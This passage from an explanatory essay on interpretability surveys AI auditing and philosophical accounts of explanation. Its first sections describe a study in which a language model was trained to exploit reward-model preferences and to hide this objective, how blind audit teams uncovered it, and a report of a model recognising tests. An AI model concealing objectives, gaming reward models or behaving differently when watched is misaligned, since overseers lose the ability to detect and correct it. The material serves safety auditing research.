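In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly at Anthropic planted a much more complicated fault. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue an objective that it would normally conceal. The objective was to give whatever answers it predicted reward models would score highly, even if users wouldn't want them. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training.

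The researchers first trained the model on invented documents, which claimed that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising answers that tell people to see a doctor. Then they trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences. It also began to act on the other five, and on new ones that it read about in a prompt, so the researchers describe it as having an objective rather than 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal any of this when asked.

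Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three received the model's weights and a large sample of its training data. Around 450 of the 4.5 million documents in the main part of that data were invented.

| Team | Access | Hours until the discovery | Total hours worked by all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data, sparse autoencoders allowed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
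| 2 | Weights and data, sparse autoencoders allowed | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | Not found after more than 14 | More than 70 |

A single researcher made Team 1's discovery by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which learned directions were active. One direction activated most strongly on the invented documents, and reading these documents was enough to explain the model's behaviour. Team 2 first listed the model's strange habits, then found a direction that became active when the model abruptly changed the subject, and eventually reached the documents through another direction.

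Team 3 used a method that requires no access to internal units. They wrote the beginning of the model's reply as a private plan for what not to mention, then let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models, which gave the team words to search for in the training data. They found their first document slightly earlier, through a coincidence involving an invented person's name, but they were about to search for the right words anyway.

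The fastest result may be weaker evidence for learned directions than it first appears. Marks and colleagues later tried semantic search, which needs much less computation and uses a small separate model to find documents similar in meaning to a query. When they entered Team 1's sentence, one of the invented documents was the 20th result. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't have revealed anything hidden inside that model. The sparse autoencoder, too, may only have matched one text about the behaviour of AI systems with another.

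The comparison between teams 3 and 4 supports the same conclusion. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so in practice its main advantage over Team 4 was the training data. Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic, and with only one team in each condition, we can't separate the effects of these differences. Still, for this fault, access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to internal units.

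Marks and colleagues did find cases in which learned directions worked better than searching the data. In one, the model answered a question about wedding rings and added the atomic number of gold. The text had no mention of reward models, but the relevant direction was the 18th most active out of a million. Searching the data using an example of odd behaviour like this usually failed, because such examples have nothing to do with AI, the subject of the invented documents. The researchers could also find the direction without an example of bad behaviour, by looking at which directions were active at the start of nearly every reply to ordinary questions. Two of these 83 directions concerned the preferences of reward models.

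This is better evidence that internal units can add something, because it connects a symptom with a cause that the symptom's wording doesn't mention. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and they admit that an auditor who didn't might not have thought of the same prompts. They conclude that internal analysis can in principle be valuable for audits, but that more tests with teams that don't know the answer are needed to be confident.

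The fault was also unusually easy to find for anyone with the data, because some documents stated its cause outright. If a model picked up a similar objective from scattered hints, there might be no such document. Learned directions would also be less useful, since auditors interpret a direction by reading the training texts that activate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the experiment that other researchers can use to compare auditing techniques.

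### Faults that nobody planted

An ordinary network has no list of known faults to check against, so a researcher who thinks she has found one has to confirm it some other way. For image classifiers this can be simple. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 without planted faults to look for natural pictures that, when pasted into a photograph, would change the network's answer to a similar class. They tested every picture by pasting it in and running the network. For all but one of the 5,000 pairs of classes they tried, they found a picture that worked on at least one photograph. For about a fifth of the pairs, the best picture worked on at least half of the photographs.

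Some of these pictures revealed faults that a person can describe. The network could label an envelope as a carton when a cat was next to it, and a tandem as a tricycle when a young child was on it. It seems to have learned these associations from the training data, which probably contained many cats in cartons and children on tricycles. Other faults were stranger, such as labeling black and white birds as killer whales.

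SNAFUE was much less successful with classes that have little in common. The researchers looked for pictures that could make a network mistake a person's clothing for a vehicle or a traffic light, which might matter for self-driving cars. Only one of 1,000 natural pictures caused this mistake in at least half of the photographs. This could mean that such faults are rare or that SNAFUE is bad at finding them, and the experiment can't show which because it had no list of known faults to check against.

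Researchers have also used both families of methods to find faults in ordinary models, as described earlier. Input scores showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", and a graph of internal channels suggested that InceptionV1 recognises tench partly by the hands holding them. We can't tell from these cases how many faults the same methods missed, because researchers tend to publish the searches that succeeded.

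Developers of language models have begun to examine internal units before releasing a model. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported finding learned directions related to recognising artificial or suspicious situations. When researchers suppressed some of these directions, the model behaved badly more often in certain tests. The model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested, so reading its outputs had already given reason for concern. The internal analysis added evidence that this recognition affected how well the model behaved, which is hard to establish from outputs alone.

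That contribution is useful and concerns a model that people actually used. But it comes from the developer's own staff, and outsiders can't tell what they missed. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's mechanisms are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

An audit of a deployed model can confirm a particular fault, but if it finds nothing, either the model is sound or the method is poor. Planted faults can help distinguish the two, because they show how often a method misses a fault known to be there. Casper and colleagues warn that such estimates may be too optimistic, since planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. A developer could still plant a few faults in a copy of a model and have the same auditors examine both versions. If the auditors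 miss the planted faults, finding none in the original is little reassurance.

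## Whether an explanation has to describe the inner workings

We can describe everything the small network does by listing its output for each of the four possible inputs. But someone who thinks that explaining a system means showing how it works would object that this list leaves out the hidden neurons, h1 and h2. No experiment on the network can settle this disagreement, since both sides accept the same outputs and differ only about what an explanation has to contain.

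Nobody could write such a list for a network that processes photographs, because there are too many possible photographs to try. So in practice, much of the dispute is about whether knowing a network's parts helps people predict what it will do with untested inputs.

### Parts, activities and organisation

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies an idea from the philosophy of biology to neural networks. XAI means "explainable AI". The idea is that we explain why something happens by finding the mechanism that produces it, which means identifying the parts, what each part does, and how they are organised. The earlier description of h1 and h2 gives this information for the small network, but the scores (3,2) contain none of it.

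Researchers look for mechanisms in three steps. They break a behaviour into smaller tasks (decomposition), find the part of the network that does each task (localisation), and put the parts back together to see whether they reproduce the behaviour (recomposition). The standard example is a study of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1. The researchers sorted the neurons in the early layers into families by what they respond to, then followed the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They found that simple edge filters combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which then combine into curves.

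The neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects instead of to curves in general, so the researchers drew artificial curves with different colours and fills. The neurons still responded. One researcher then set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the description, and that network responded to the same pictures in much the same way as InceptionV1. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong description would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

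Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that most work on explaining AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, which matches one method to one person's question in one situation. They accept that this is useful and that LIME, for example, helps people choose between classifiers. But they object that even a large collection of such explanations doesn't explain how the system works as a whole, which people need to understand to anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

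Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that links text to images. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A heatmap would highlight the label, but it wouldn't show why CLIP relies on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This makes it easy to predict that other written labels will fool CLIP too. An engineer could also learn this by sticking labels on many objects and counting the errors, but only after thinking to test labels. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed the problem.

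They also cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system should "fully understand" its "capacities and limitations". That wording doesn't mention mechanisms, so it supports their argument only if testing can't provide that understanding.

### Objections to the mechanist argument

Kästner and Crook answer several objections. One is that large models have too many parameters to examine. GPT-3 alone has 175 billion. They reply that researchers don't have to examine every parameter, because they look for patterns, which often repeat many times in a network. Another objection is that decades of work haven't fully explained the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are easier to study because we know every connection weight and can carry out any experiment exactly.

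A third objection is that researchers can't explain large models as fast as companies build them. Kästner and Crook reply that findings about one model may carry over to others. Studies cited by Hu and colleagues offer some support, since the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across networks while the components that carried it out changed. If that is typical, the general account carries over, but researchers have to find the parts again in each model. Kästner and Crook also suggest that delay could be useful because it would give slow political processes time to react. That may be a good reason to deploy models slowly, but it doesn't show that explanations must describe mechanisms.

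Rabiza considers the more basic objection that a neural network may not be a mechanism. Strict mechanists want every relevant part described, including the physical ones. A network is a mathematical specification that usually runs as matrix arithmetic on ordinary chips, and no piece of the chip corresponds to h1. Rabiza replies that we can describe the network's functional parts and leave out the hardware, because it seldom affects whether a decision is right. The hardware can matter in a self-driving car, where a slow processor might cause a failure.

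This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case against input scores. If mechanists can leave out the chips because most questions don't depend on them, then how much detail an explanation needs depends on the question. A defender of input scores can then argue that some questions don't depend on the neurons either.

### Useful falsehoods

LIME describes a network as if it added up its inputs, which is false for almost any network that needs explaining. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses Rudin's well-known criticism that such explanations "must be wrong" and that people should therefore stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions.

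But scientists often use false models. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this has almost no effect on how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Leaving the interactions out simplifies the law and shows that they don't matter under those conditions. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate distortion an idealisation. According to one defence that Sullivan examines, LIME also idealises, because it simplifies the model, picks out the features that made a difference, and concentrates on a single pattern in the model's behaviour. On this view, an explanation can misdescribe the model's inner workings and still help someone understand a decision.

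Sullivan agrees that a false idealisation can be acceptable, and asks when one fails. One example comes from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 km, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and its makers later removed the assumption. Under the theory of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a model may distort only what makes no difference to what it explains. The Dutch assumption broke this rule because it changed the model's estimate of how much pollution came from each source.

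Sullivan proposes tests for whether an explanation method follows the rule. The first is that the simplified model should give the same result as the original for every input. We can try this on LIME and the small network, supposing again that the bank approves a loan when the output is at least 2:

| Input | Network | LIME, closer copies count more | LIME, all copies count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
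| (0,0) | 0 | −2.25 | −1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 5 | 4.75 | 4 |

The first version of LIME reproduces all of the network's decisions, though none of its exact outputs, so it passes if we only want to explain the decisions. The second version fails because it would approve the applicant with only x1 on, whom the network refuses. The two versions differ only in a setting that the user chooses. For real models, Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method matched the original model in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse.

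A simplified model can pass this test by reaching the right decisions for the wrong reasons. The first version of LIME adds 3 for x2 whatever x1 is, but in the network x2 adds nothing unless x1 is on. A second test is to remove every feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant, which should leave the decision unchanged. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested this directly. The experiment in which Han and colleagues altered low-ranked features comes close, but its results depended on the kind of alteration, so anyone using the second test first has to define what removing a feature means.

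A third version of the tests requires only that a rule hold with a high enough probability. Sullivan thinks this could be enough for someone looking for faults in a model, but not for a person who wants the actual reason for a decision about her.

Simplified models also differ in who uses them. Physicists know that gas particles interact, so the ideal gas law doesn't mislead them. A loan applicant who sees a list of weighted features can't know that it comes from a straight-line approximation unless the bank tells her. Sullivan also suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. This might suit engineers who audit a model, but conflicting explanations could easily confuse everyone else.

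### Networks that may be too large to take apart

Even a successful mechanistic explanation usually covers very little of a network. The curve detectors studied in InceptionV1, a 22-layer network, are 10 neurons in the fifth layer. Their circuit has about 50,000 parameters, roughly 1% of the network's total. Rabiza suggested in 2024 that small, local mechanisms might be the best we can hope for.

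Rabiza (2026) argues in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* that in a large network, the behaviour of each part may depend on so many others that describing the parts separately doesn't explain the whole. Rabiza proposes explaining behaviour by the overall structure of the network or its data instead, such as the pattern of connections. Such an explanation has to show that the behaviour would have been different if the structure had been different.

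In a simple example from earlier work by Olah, points on a line belong to two classes. Class A covers the middle, from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B covers both ends, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with one hidden neuron can't separate the two classes if its activation function always rises, as the sigmoid function does. The neuron's activation then only rises or only falls along the line, so a cut-off can divide the line in only one place, but separating the middle from both ends requires two cuts. Adding more layers with one neuron each doesn't help, because their combined output still only rises or only falls.

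A network with two hidden neurons can classify the points correctly. One neuron switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a point belongs to class A if only the first is on. So the network with one neuron fails because it has too few neurons, whatever its weights are, and we can explain this without finding out what that neuron learned. Rabiza's claim that the larger network would classify the points correctly is slightly too strong, because training still has to find suitable weights, but the explanation for the smaller network's failure is a mathematical fact.

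Few real cases are this clear. One of the better ones is Gabrielsson and Carlsson's study of the first-layer filters in image networks. These filters tend to form a circle, in which neighbouring filters detect edges at slightly different angles. Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained networks on handwritten digits with the first layer fixed to an ideal circle, fixed to random filters, or free to learn. The networks with the ideal circle did substantially better than the others on a different collection of digits. This shows that adding the structure improves performance, but nobody tested whether removing it from a trained network makes performance worse.

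Rabiza admits that many of the other studies report only correlations, and calls their results candidate explanations. These studies also mostly concern a network's overall performance, and a network's general structure seldom explains why it made a particular mistake. For now, this approach adds a third kind of explanation but doesn't replace the other two. It also shows that an explanation can be about the inside of a network without assigning a function to each part.

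### A refused loan applicant

Suppose an applicant has x1 on and x2 off. The network outputs 1, so the bank refuses her a loan. With a baseline of (0,0), the Shapley value of x2 is 0, yet switching x2 on would raise the output to 5 and get her the loan. The bank could find this out by running the model once more and tell her without mentioning h1.

Sullivan points out that advising someone how to reverse a decision differs from explaining it. Suppose a model refused someone mainly because of her gender, but would have approved her if she had less debt. "Pay off some debt" is good advice, but it leaves out the main reason for the refusal, which is the one she could contest. Good advice also depends on facts outside the model. If she changes jobs to raise her income, she also shortens the time she has held her job, which may count against her. That connection is a fact about jobs, so neither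 her scores nor a complete description of the network's neurons would reveal it.

A description of the mechanism might also be useless to her because she couldn't follow it. Rabiza adopts Doran and colleagues' distinction between an interpretable system, whose workings a user can study, and a comprehensible one, which comes with words or pictures the user can understand. Finding the mechanism helps make a system interpretable but not necessarily comprehensible. Following the mechanism may require technical training, and the network may rely on patterns for which people have no concept. Rabiza suggests giving developers the details and other users a simplified summary, perhaps a short list of weighted features.

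That summary could look exactly like the output of LIME, but someone would have checked it against the mechanism. Kästner and Crook note that ordinary people often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it well. The applicant doesn't need to know how the network works, but she has more reason to trust her explanation if somebody does.

### An engineer who wants to know if a fault will recur

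An engineer's question is harder because it covers inputs that nobody has seen. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the history of scurvy. In the 18th century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cure the disease, and in 1797 the British navy began giving its sailors a daily ration. Yet for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. People had made it less effective by boiling the juice to preserve it, storing it in copper tubes, or replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The identification of vitamin C, reported in 1933, explained these failures.

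Lind's result is similar to an input score, since it showed that lemons made a difference but not why. More trials could have shown that boiling ruins the juice, even without chemistry. But someone has to suspect boiling before they test it, and people who know about vitamin C have a reason to suspect it.

An engineer who knows only that a paper label fooled CLIP might blur paper labels and consider the problem solved. If he knows that some of its neurons respond to written names, he will also worry that packaging and shop signs could fool it. A description of the inner workings is clearly more useful here, and it only has to cover the part of the network responsible for the fault. He still has to test packaging and signs, because other parts of the network may also react to text.

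Researchers can sometimes find out what a network has learned without looking inside it. Boge and Mosig separate this question from the question of how the network works. In particle physics, researchers wanted to know whether a network had learned certain physical quantities by itself. The network hardly improved when they added these quantities to the training data, but its performance collapsed when they removed all information about them. They could infer, without examining any neurons, that the network had been computing the quantities from the data.

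An engineer who suspects that his model relies on a particular cue could likewise remove it from the data and retrain. This tells him whether the cue is useful for the task, but he can only test cues he already suspects. As with ROAR, the result also comes from a new network, and the one already in use may rely on something else.

Boge and Mosig think that whether an explanation succeeds generally depends on the aims of the people giving and asking for it, and the two cases here support that. They add that researchers should make explanations testable, which seems a more useful requirement than that every explanation describe a mechanism. "Switching x2 on would get you the loan" and "these neurons respond to written names" can both be checked, though only the second is about the inside of a network.

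### Access, cost and scope

The choice also depends on what people can access and how much computation they can run. For a model with 10 input features, exact Shapley values require 2^10 = 1,024 runs and occlusion requires 11, while a gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. If the user fills in absent features with values from 100 examples instead of a single baseline, exact Shapley values require 102,301 runs, because every set of features except the complete one needs 100 runs.

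| Method | Access needed | Computation | Human labelling | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 10 features | Outputs | 11 runs | None | One prediction |
| Exact Shapley values, 10 features | Outputs | 1,024 runs | None | One prediction |
| Gradient | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | None | Small changes to one input |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | None | One prediction |
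| Ablating units one at a time | Weights | One run per unit, plus one | None for the scores, but someone must find out what the units mean | One prediction or a whole dataset |
| Network Dissection | Activations | One pass through a labelled image collection | Labels for many concepts, mostly pixel by pixel | All inputs, if the label is right |
| Descriptions by a language model | Activations | About $1,300 for 1.5 million units | None, except to check the results | All inputs, if the description is right |
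| Tracing a circuit by hand | Weights | Many separate experiments | Expert judgement at each step | One behaviour |

The $1,300 is EleutherAI's estimate for GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. At the same price per unit, 10 million descriptions would cost just under $9,000. The estimate doesn't include training the sparse autoencoder or collecting activations from a larger model. Kästner and Crook give no figure for a full mechanistic study, but they expect it to require much more money and labour than applying an existing method to a well-defined question, and think it may be worth paying for only when the stakes are high. Most of the cost is probably in the last row of the table, where experts have to work out how the units combine and test their account. They still have to do this when the descriptions are cheap, especially since many of the descriptions are wrong.

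A bank has to compute input scores again for each applicant. For a million applicants, occlusion would take 11 million runs of the model, and exact Shapley values would take just over a billion. Describing the units takes the same amount of work however many people apply, but the description may no longer be correct once the bank retrains the model. The occlusion software would work on the new model without any changes.
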